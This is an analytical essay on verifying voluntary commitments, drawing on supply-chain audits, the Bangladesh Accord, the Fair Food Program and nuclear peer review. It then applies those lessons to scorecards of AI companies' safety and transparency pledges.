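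Knai and colleagues evaluated the food pledges of the Public Health Responsibility Deal in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (2015), and the alcohol pledges separately. They read what each company said it would do and looked for signs that it had begun or planned each action before it signed. They judged that many of the actions were probably under way already and could clearly credit the Deal with only a minority. Companies also tended to favour giving people information over measures with stronger evidence behind them, such as higher prices.

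Suppose a hypothetical company signs a pledge and later reports 20 actions. It had started 12 of them before signing. Another five began afterwards but appear in a business plan that predates the pledge, and the remaining three don't appear in any earlier record. Under a strict count, the pledge accounts for only those three actions, or 15 per cent. A generous count adds the five planned actions, since the pledge may have kept them from being dropped, and reaches 40 per cent. A scorecard that measured only whether the company had done what it promised would give it 100 per cent.

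This method depends on what companies choose to write down, and when reports are vague, researchers must rely heavily on their own judgement. It can also understate a programme's effect, because a company that knows a pledge is coming may act early, and its action will then look as if it would have happened anyway. Still, the method suits AI commitments better than a regression does, because there are few signatories and many of their practices can be dated, such as OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-4.

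### When self-policing is more than symbolic

The EPA also runs a scheme that lowers penalties for companies that look for, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used it to study which companies follow through on a commitment to police themselves. They compared American industrial plants that had made this commitment with plants that had not, using a sample of plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

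Plants were more likely to keep the commitment where regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. This agrees with the theory that a promise needs a real chance that violations will be detected, and it suggests that self-policing can't replace inspectors. However, plants that committed under an explicit threat of sanctions followed through less often than plants that committed without one. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through.

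The finding about threats is hard to explain if companies respond only to penalties. Short and Toffel argue that coercion undermines managers' own willingness to comply. But a selection effect could produce the same pattern, because a company that signs without being threatened may have meant to comply all along, while a threatened one may sign to placate the regulator. Under either explanation, a promise made to avoid an imminent penalty deserves less trust than one made under routine inspection.

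### Employees who expose wrongdoing

Inspectors often have to rely on what people inside a company will tell them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey, taken weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, in which about 46 per cent of the drilling contractor's crew felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, 7 per cent. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

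Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Rewards are a plausible cause of the difference, but health-care staff may also find fraud easier to recognise, for instance when a hospital bills for treatment it never gave. The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and didn't report it.

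Most whistleblowing reports stay inside the company. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained more than a million internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for American public companies. Companies whose employees used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts in those they did face.

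The obvious explanation is that managers learned of problems early enough to fix them. Another is that well-run companies have both trusting employees and fewer violations, in which case opening a hotline at a badly run company might achieve little. A third is that internal reporting keeps problems from regulators without solving them. The amount a company pays in lawsuits and fines can fall even if the harm does not.

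### Unions and safety in coal mines

In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) studied injuries in American underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. To distinguish a drop in injuries from a drop in reporting, she separated deaths and serious traumatic injuries, which are hard to hide, from minor injuries, which miners might be too frightened to report.

Unionised mines had roughly 15 to 30 per cent fewer traumatic injuries than comparable non-union mines. They also had fewer deaths, but deaths are so rare that the estimates range very widely. Yet union mines recorded more injuries in total. The most likely explanation is that they were safer and their miners also reported more of the minor injuries. Boudreau interpreted her injury figures from Bangladesh in the same way.

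Morantz's study was observational, so unionised mines may have been safer for other reasons, such as their geology or owners. She adjusted for many features of the mines but could not measure everything. Separating serious from minor injuries is still useful, because an official who ranked the mines by total injuries would have concluded that unions made them more dangerous.

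## Case histories of codes that failed and agreements that held

Case histories can show where a warning got lost, which adds to the evidence from audit records that auditors miss violations. Two of the best-documented cases are the garment-factory disasters in Karachi in September 2012 and near Dhaka in April 2013, which together killed nearly 1,400 people in buildings that auditors had visited. Such accounts can't prove that a different safeguard would have worked, because people who reconstruct a disaster seldom look at factories that had the same faults but no disaster.

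### Ali Enterprises, Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory killed more than 250 people. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* that the factory had received SA8000 certification three weeks before the fire. SA8000 is a voluntary standard covering nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages.

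Social Accountability International, a New York non-profit, created the standard, and a related body accredits the firms that certify factories. One of those firms, RINA of Italy, issued the certificate without visiting the factory. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, RINA subcontracted the visits to a Pakistani company, RI&CA, which was not accredited and had an unusually high rate of approvals.

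Social Accountability International said that two auditors had made two visits and spent ten audit days on site, slightly more than the average for the Fair Wear Foundation's thorough audits. Their task included fire safety, which they found satisfactory. But the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and labour-rights groups, reports that the auditors described one production unit when there were three, and left out a wooden mezzanine that anyone entering the block would have seen. They recorded two exits on each floor, which was wrong for at least two floors, and fire training that never took place. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, Social Accountability International's own inquiry concluded that the auditors had overlooked falsified documents and had not gained access to parts of the factory.

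The workers knew how the factory really operated, but survivors told the New York Times that they had to lie to auditors or lose their jobs. When the fire started, there was no alarm. The mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs, and locked exits and barred windows trapped people inside. The newspaper also reported that some workers had to save garments before they could leave.

The main buyer was KiK, a German discount retailer. KiK said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings were left, and that it had therefore placed its orders in good faith. RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied with the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions changed in the two months before the fire. Later changes could explain some of the discrepancies, since a manager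 can lock a door in seconds, but they are a much less convincing explanation for the missing exits and the two production units the auditors didn't mention. RINA says it cannot release the audit report for legal reasons.

Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that in September 2020 a Karachi court sentenced two men to death for setting the fire and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison. Even if arson started the fire, the state of the building affected how many people got out. Forensic Architecture, a research agency at Goldsmiths, University of London, reconstructed the fire and concluded that a few minor safety improvements could have saved hundreds of lives. The agency did this work for lawyers helping survivors sue KiK, so its estimate deserves some caution.

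After the fire, in December 2012, KiK also signed a memorandum agreeing to pay $1 million in immediate relief and to negotiate long-term compensation. It paid the relief, but by July 2014 it was arguing that the memorandum was not legally binding. In 2016, after survivors sued it in Germany, KiK agreed to pay about $5 million more.

### Rana Plaza

At least 29 clothing brands bought from the five factories in the Rana Plaza building, which collapsed on 24 April 2013. One was Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, whose code required suppliers to obey local law and provide a safe workplace. Loblaw bought clothes through an intermediary from New Wave, a company that worked on floors the building's owner had added illegally.

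Loblaw hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas to check New Wave against its code. Loblaw chose a basic audit, which cost $1,200 according to The Law of Work and did not cover whether the building was structurally sound. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) reports that the auditors recorded 30 violations of the code in 2011 and 2012, including New Wave's failure to produce a business licence. In their 2011 report, the auditors also noted that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of illegally built floors. Loblaw did not follow up on any of the violations. A broader audit might have identified the danger more clearly, but it would have achieved little if Loblaw had ignored those findings too.

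In June 2012 another inspection company, TÜV Rheinland, visited Phantom Apparel, a different factory in the building. Its client belonged to the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a European buyers' group whose members can look up one another's audit results. TÜV Rheinland later said that building safety was outside its task, yet it had praised the building's "good construction quality" in its report. A buyer would have been better off if the report hadn't mentioned the construction. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which filed a complaint about the audit, says in *More for show than safety* that the report also failed to note child labour and forced overtime.

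Cracks appeared in the Rana Plaza building the day before it collapsed. Despite public warnings that the building was unsafe, New Wave's managers ordered their employees back to work the next morning. According to Apparel Insider's *Canadian court dismisses Rana Plaza class action*, the employees had to finish 24,000 pairs of jeans for Joe Fresh, Loblaw's clothing line. By then an inspector could have told them little they didn't already know, but they needed a safe way to refuse. SOMO's *Fatal Fashion*, published six weeks earlier with the Clean Clothes Campaign, had warned that garment workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan could not freely report hazards because they were not organised.

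Survivors and relatives of the dead sued Loblaw and the auditor, Bureau Veritas, in Ontario and lost before trial. The appeal court held that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty because it had never undertaken to inspect the structure, according to *Court of Appeal Affirms Decision to Dismiss the Rana Plaza Class Action*, a summary by Bureau Veritas's law firm, Bennett Jones. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in 2019.

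This ruling gives companies a reason to keep audits narrow. A buyer that had commissioned a structural survey and ignored the result would probably have been easier to sue than one that had never commissioned one. Doorey also criticises the first judge for praising Loblaw's programme as something the law should encourage, even though the company had not acted on what its auditors found.

### Why audits miss so much

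LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017), in *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime*, asked people in the business why this happens. They surveyed 31 suppliers of consumer goods at a trade fair in Guangzhou, China, in 2012 and interviewed 38 auditors and company staff in North America and Britain. Only two interviewees spoke positively about audits' effect on standards. The sample was not random, so the findings don't establish how common each problem is. But many of the critics made their living from audits or relied on them, so they had little reason to exaggerate the flaws.

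The company that commissions an audit decides how far it extends. One auditor said his firm would go as far down the supply chain as the brand wanted. Many retailers audit only the factories they buy from directly and expect those factories to check their own subcontractors, but many suppliers interviewed at one fair said they didn't do this. Some suppliers secretly moved production to "shadow factories" that no auditor visited. A retail manager recalled that many brands were surprised to learn that their clothes had been made at Rana Plaza.

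Factories usually know when auditors are coming, which gives managers time to coach workers and prepare the false records found in the larger audit studies. Many suppliers also hire former auditors to help them pass. One factory supplied two brands, one of which wanted fire extinguishers 36 inches off the ground and the other 32, so it was advised to install two hooks and move the extinguisher between them. The factory could then satisfy both brands without making anyone safer, which is a small example of means–ends decoupling.

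Audit reports normally go only to the client. Hansae Vietnam, a complex of 12 factories that supplied Nike and other brands, received 26 audits in 2015, all confidential, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. After two strikes, the Worker Rights Consortium, an American monitoring group, interviewed workers away from the site and found forced overtime, the dismissal of pregnant workers and dangerous heat. Since the audits are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the auditors missed these problems or the brands learned of them and did nothing.

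Sometimes an audit detects a dangerous breach but no consequences follow. Walmart's programme gave the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh a poor rating, but the factory carried on producing. Less than a year after the rating, in November 2012, a fire there killed at least 112 workers.

Buyers can also undermine their own codes through the prices and deadlines they set. A plastics supplier told LeBaron and colleagues that he could fill an order of 50 containers a month with only 100 workers by using "overtime". A retail manager said that suppliers cared only about the price and quality in the purchase order. The jeans order at Rana Plaza is an extreme case of deadline pressure, though nothing in these accounts suggests that Loblaw knew about the cracks when New Wave sent people back in.

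### The Bangladesh Accord

Within weeks of the collapse, clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with global and Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which signed as a witness, says the negotiators designed several of the Accord's terms to correct earlier failures.

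The Accord hired its own engineers to inspect buildings, wiring and fire safety. They worked under an independent inspector who could order repairs and publish the findings. Each inspection report and repair plan went online in English and Bangla, so all buyers could see the same information and workers could read about their own building. Workers learned at staff meetings how to complain to the Accord and that they had a right to refuse unsafe work. That right could have saved lives on the morning of the Rana Plaza collapse if people had trusted it enough to use it.

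Brands had to make their suppliers meet the repair deadlines, and had to negotiate terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs. A factory that refused to cooperate could lose the business of all the brands at once. If a brand broke its own obligations, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. Two global union federations brought such cases in 2016, and both brands settled. One agreed in early 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers.

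When the first agreement ended in May 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards from its initial inspections. Most factories had missed their original deadlines, and only about a tenth had completed every repair.

At Multifabs, a factory in Dhaka, the engineers' follow-up visits provided a check on the factory's own reports. The engineers found 102 hazards there in April 2014. By May 2016 their list had grown to 131, of which the factory had corrected 68. In June the factory reported that all but one of its 45 electrical problems were fixed or awaiting verification. When the engineers returned in August, they counted 54 electrical problems and could confirm repairs to only 33.

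TÜV Rheinland also audited Multifabs at about this time, in one day, for the Business Social Compliance Initiative. It gave the factory a B for health and safety and required no follow-up, although the Accord had just listed 63 uncorrected hazards on a public website. But the Accord left boilers to the government, and in July 2017 a boiler at Multifabs exploded and killed 13 people. TÜV Rheinland's audit was supposed to cover boilers, but its auditors seem to have relied on a maintenance schedule instead of inspecting the machinery.

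A comparison with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose suppliers took part in Boudreau's experiment, also favours the Accord. In 2016 the Accord's witness signatories examined 175 factories that belonged to both programmes. For more than half, the Accord's records showed worrying delays in serious repairs while the Alliance listed the factory as "on track". The witness signatories had a stake in this result, and the two programmes may have defined "on track" differently. Still, the Accord's reports were public, so anyone could check its side of the comparison.

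The published reports are good evidence that the repairs took place, but weaker evidence that the arbitration clause caused them. Factories were not randomly assigned to the Accord, and the Alliance, the government and worried buyers were all demanding repairs in the same years. Collapses on the scale of Rana Plaza are also so rare that their absence since then does not show whether the Accord prevented one.

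Critics objected to who paid for repairs and who controlled the Accord. Factory owners bore much of the cost, and the labour scholar Mark Anner found that buyers paid lower prices for Bangladeshi trousers in the years after the collapse. Owners and the government resented a foreign body that could cut a factory off from most of its customers. The Accord also covered only factories that supplied its signatories and did little about wages.

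A Bangladeshi court order in 2018 threatened to close the Accord's Dhaka office, and in June 2020 a local organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the factory inspections in Bangladesh, which it still carries out. Factory owners have as many seats on its board as brands or unions do, so they have a say in how inspections work, and the inspectors are less independent of them than they were at first. Brands and unions preserved the binding obligations in a separate International Accord in 2021, later extended it to Pakistan, and renewed it in November 2023 for three years, with an automatic renewal for three more.

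### The Fair Food Program

The Fair Food Program uses a similar threat on American farms, but workers have a larger role in it. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in southwest Florida, spent years campaigning against restaurant chains and supermarkets that bought Florida tomatoes. One after another, these companies signed agreements to pay a premium of about a penny a pound, which growers pass on to workers, and to buy only from growers who follow the coalition's code.

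Brudney argues in *Decent Labour Standards in Corporate Supply Chains* that outside monitors seldom reach workers away from the workplace without help from a union or another workers' organisation. Here such an organisation created the rules. The code bans forced labour and sexual assault, as many codes do, but it also bans a practice that an outsider might never have noticed. Crew leaders used to make pickers, who were paid by the bucket, heap tomatoes above the rim for no extra pay.

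Workers learn about the code from other workers, during paid time. They can report a problem by telephone at any hour to the Fair Food Standards Council, a monitoring body that the coalition launched in 2011. The council's staff investigate the complaint and agree on a remedy with the grower. They also audit growers every year, examining payrolls and interviewing a large share of the workforce. Auditors use the complaints to decide where to look, and they can also find problems that nobody dared to report.

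A grower that commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one faces suspension, and participating buyers must then stop purchasing from it. The grower cannot easily replace them, because they include several of the largest food companies in the country. The buyers have also agreed not to overlook a violation because a supplier is cheap.

Brudney credits the programme with a substantial wage increase and much better conditions for tens of thousands of workers by 2015. He acknowledges comments on his chapter from the coalition's co-founder and the head of the monitoring council, so it is a sympathetic account. Nearly all of Florida's large tomato growers had joined by then, which leaves few farms for comparison. Still, this improvement is easier to attribute to a programme than most are, because forced labour and unpaid work had persisted in those fields for decades before the programme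 began.

The main criticism is that the programme depends on large buyers, and it took boycotts and years of campaigning to bring them in. Buyers can also avoid it by purchasing elsewhere, as the hamburger chain Wendy's did when it declined to join and moved its tomato purchases out of Florida. The premium is small per pound, but paying investigators to answer calls and interview thousands of people is expensive, and the council has relied heavily on foundation grants.

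Florida tomatoes were also an unusually favourable case, with a few growers in one region selling a perishable crop to a few well-known brands. The programme has since spread to other crops and states, but Brudney considers whether it could work in the Asian garment industry, where production crosses national borders, a complicated question. Fashion brands can move their orders to another country much more easily than tomato growers can relocate.

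### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators built a system that relies much less on workers and the public. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each site, watches people work and grades the plant. Chief executives hear the results in front of their peers at an annual meeting.

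Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Federal law also requires all the other operators to contribute if damages from an accident exceed the responsible operator's own insurance, up to a maximum that is now more than $100 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the institute's grades into account when it sets premiums. These arrangements reduce the free-riding that weakens other industry programmes, because a careless operator costs its peers money and their insurer can charge it higher premiums.

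The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't close a reactor, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can. Their actions reinforced each other, in a partly unplanned way, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure had not been enough on its own, but INPO's long record of criticism made its verdict hard to dismiss.

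| | Who inspects | Who sees the findings | What can follow a serious failure | What workers can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factory audit | A firm that the brand or factory pays | Usually the client | The brand may cancel orders | Answer questions, often with managers nearby |
| Bangladesh Accord, 2013–2018 | Engineers employed by the Accord | Everyone | Factories lose signatory brands; unions can take brands to arbitration | Complain, refuse unsafe work, and help govern through unions |
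| Fair Food Program | A council launched by the workers' coalition | The coalition and participating companies; some results are public | Participating buyers stop purchasing | Shape the code, teach it and report violations |
| INPO | Institute staff and people from other plants | The operator, its peers, the insurer and the regulator | Higher premiums and peer pressure; the NRC can shut the plant | Speak to reviewers; report separately to the NRC |

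INPO's reports are confidential, as factory audits are. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC did not have to release safety reports that INPO had given it. Operators argue that people speak more frankly when a report won't be published. Confidentiality probably did less damage in the nuclear industry than in the garment industry because the rivals, insurer and regulator who learned the results all had something to lose from an accident. The public still has to trust them.

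Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year around 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the corrosion for several years.

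In 1979 most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could let a visitor from another company see how they worked. AI developers do compete, and an engineer visiting from a rival might leave with valuable secrets. When something goes wrong at one AI developer, the reputations of the others may suffer, but no law requires them to help pay for the damage, as one does for reactor operators after an accident at another operator's plant.

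## How AI companies score against their public commitments

Few outsiders have inspected an AI company from the inside, as INPO's visiting teams inspect nuclear plants, so most attempts to check AI companies' promises start from what the companies publish. One detailed example, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on what they had disclosed by 31 December 2024.

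### Thirty indicators for eight promises

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company one or zero on every indicator, for 480 scores in total. They counted only what a company had disclosed itself, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They searched company documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

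That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two people giving out points at random, at about the study's average rate, would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments and uneven documentation. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total, so a gap of one or two indicators between companies means little.

To earn the point for the commitment to outside red-teaming, for example, a company had to describe an organised exercise devoted to it, keep that exercise distinct from its own staff's testing, and explain what the outsiders did. A bug bounty, which pays anyone who reports a flaw, didn't count.

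All 16 companies committed to outside red-teaming by signing, but only eight earned the point for showing that they had implemented it in some form. Anthropic earned it by describing its work with outside biosecurity experts, and Stability AI by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. Adobe scored zero because it could point only to security researchers and a bounty. Salesforce also scored zero because it gave too little detail about the two external exercises it reported. The score doesn't measure how much access the outsiders had or whether anyone fixed what they found.

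### What the scores show

On average, companies earned 53.3 per cent of the points. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3 per cent.

All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them, but only five reported tests for severe risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only those two showed red-teaming across all the risks the commitment lists. This broadly fits the prediction that companies keep easy promises more often than demanding ones. MIT Technology Review had questioned the first seven signatories a year after they signed and, according to Wang and colleagues, also found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

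The highest average, 92.2 per cent, was for watermarking. Fourteen companies got full marks, but the researchers gave several of them, including Anthropic, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI, all four points by default because their flagship models produced neither images nor audio. The eight companies whose models did produce images or audio averaged 83.9 per cent. Excluding the four watermarking indicators would lower Salesforce's total score from 50 to 42 per cent.

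The lowest average was for protecting model weights, which the paper puts at 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The difference is almost certainly due to Palantir, which the researchers gave three default points because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. The companies earned 11 of a possible 48 points with those three and 8 without them. The abstract's 17 per cent is the better figure, since a default point isn't evidence of security. Without the default points, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The abstract of the published conference version puts the overall mean slightly lower, at 52 per cent.

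A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Salesforce's two red-teaming exercises, for example, may have been excellent. A one can also be too generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

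### Whether the promises made the difference

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Members earned two of the information-sharing points largely by belonging to the forum, but this accounts for at most about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69.0 per cent against 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If those practices were already in place before the companies signed, the gap is a selection effect.

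The study can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and doesn't include companies that didn't sign. Companies may also have earned some points for things they did before signing. The researchers' automated search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures. As evidence that Salesforce protects children, they cited a 2019 source on its role in an industry task force.

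### Security details that companies keep secret

A company didn't have to reveal much about how it protects model weights to earn a point. Anthropic earned one because it indicated in its safety framework that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. OpenAI earned one by describing a service that controls which staff can reach sensitive resources, including weights. A company that scored zero can reply that describing its defences would help thieves, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say a little more without danger.

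The reply is much stronger for operational details, such as which alarms protect a particular server. A scorecard that uses only public documents cannot check these details. INPO's reports are confidential too, but an insurer and a regulator can act on them.

Companies averaged 34.4 per cent on bounties, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poor excuse for these low scores, because a bounty attracts reports only if outsiders know it exists.

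### Two indices that ask different questions

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than public commitments. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms, though not every expert graded every area.

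On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta followed with 1.32, then Z.ai with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud with 0.87. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index doesn't assess the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. Companies therefore don't directly lose points for this lack of disclosure, as they did in the White House study.

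The institute's own priorities affect these grades. One of the six equally weighted areas is preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, where no company did better than a D+. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still lose marks. The experts also decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason for every score.

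*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures only disclosure. Its 100 indicators cover areas such as a model's training data, its size and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

| Scorecard | What earns a high score | Main evidence | Who did best |
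|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public proof of the eight White House promises | Companies' own disclosures, to December 2024 | OpenAI, then Anthropic and Google |
| Future of Life Institute | Good practice in six areas, as experts judge it | Public sources, benchmark tests and a survey, to June 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Stanford CRFM | Disclosure of facts about a model and its developer | Companies' reports, or the team's own research, in 2025 | IBM |

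OpenAI ranked first of 16 companies on the White House commitments and second of nine in the safety index, but last of the six companies that the transparency index has scored in every edition. It earned no points in the transparency index for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture. OpenAI had never promised the White House that it would publish that information, so all three rankings can be right.

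IBM is the opposite case. It scored 95 for transparency but only 53.3 per cent on the White House commitments, with no points for red-teaming or protecting model weights. Stanford CRFM found that companies selling to other businesses were considerably more transparent, perhaps because their customers ask for documentation before they buy, but those customers may have little reason to ask about biological weapons.

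These differences probably owe more to the questions than to the people who scored the answers. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the study adapted the index's method. (Klyman later joined Google, after the team had finalised the 2025 scores, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, disclose.)

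### Tracking the promises made at Seoul

Outside monitors can easily track which Seoul signatories have published a safety framework. METR keeps a list, and the Future of Life Institute includes the Seoul commitments among the ten indicators for its information-sharing grade. But a record of who has published a framework doesn't distinguish detailed frameworks from vague ones.

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates the content of companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four headings: how a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what safeguards it plans, and who has the authority to act. The institute's own experts assign its grades, which may therefore differ from SaferAI's ratings. In July 2026 they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

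The experts complained that the frameworks rarely contained numerical thresholds, so the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its internal safety advisers, and Google DeepMind for not specifying who makes the final decision. Both weaknesses make it harder to prove that a company has broken its commitments.

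The other four companies had published no framework. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), had signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral got an F and Z.ai a D-. The experts gave some credit for signing relevant commitments and for having a dedicated safety team, so a company could earn marks for a promise it had not kept.

Companies with a framework did not always get a better grade for current harms, which draws on outside benchmark tests and reported incidents. Meta and xAI, which had frameworks, got a D- and an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none, each got a C-. The frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, so these grades don't show that Meta or xAI broke theirs. But they are a reason not to treat a published framework as a sign of careful conduct in general.

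A company can also make its framework easier to comply with by rewriting it. The experts said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A tracker that compared each company only with its latest framework would have missed this. Somebody has to keep the old versions and compare them, and much of that work depends on very few people. Zach Stein-Perlman created two of the trackers that the institute cites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, and as of July 2026 he had last updated both in September 2025.

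### The 2024 accord on elections

A promise with a fixed test date should be easier to judge. In February 2024, a year with many elections, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich on AI-generated material meant to deceive voters. Their eight promises included assessing their models for election risks, detecting deceptive material and telling the public about their policies. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported.

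The companies had three opportunities to report. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85 per cent gave him some information. The accord's own website offered to publish updates in September, but fewer than half of the companies sent one. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked all 27 for more in December, and 12 replied. More companies may have answered Warner because he had more power to act against them if they didn't, which would fit the theory. But he also asked first, and some companies may have felt they had nothing to add by December.

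The Brennan Center used each company's best answer from the three occasions and rated each promise as met, partly met, or "failure to report/no progress". The last category combines companies that did nothing with companies that acted but didn't report it. According to the center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers assumed good faith and did not check companies' claims against outside information.

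Even with this generous method, many promises earned only a partial rating. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no measures. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative without describing any contribution. Google was more specific, and reported contributing 25 million euros to a fact-checking fund. Across the three occasions, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight promises on average.

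The Brennan Center acknowledged having no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. This does not show that the accord worked, because the outcomes might have been the same without it. For future accords, the center proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits. The Gujarat reform used a similar fund, but one backed by a regulator.

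### Whether scoring changes companies

In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which presented the first edition in 2023, Bommasani, one of the index's creators, hoped the scores would motivate companies to become more transparent.

Scorecards seemed at first to change what AI companies do. The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the team began asking companies to submit reports about themselves. On average, a company's report revealed previously unpublished information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This is the best evidence that a scorecard has changed companies' behaviour, because they gave the information in response to the team's request. Some might have published it eventually anyway, and the two editions did not cover all the same companies, so the whole 21-point rise can't be credited to the index.

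In 2025 the average fell to 41, and Stanford CRFM reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report dropped from 74 to 30 per cent. The average fell partly because the team had made several indicators harder and added four low-scoring companies. Without those four, the average would have been about 50. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, while IBM and Writer improved considerably.

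Rankings are a better guide than scores here because a harder test affects every company's score. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025. AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second. Low scores did not shame Meta or OpenAI into disclosing more, even if they had that effect on other companies.

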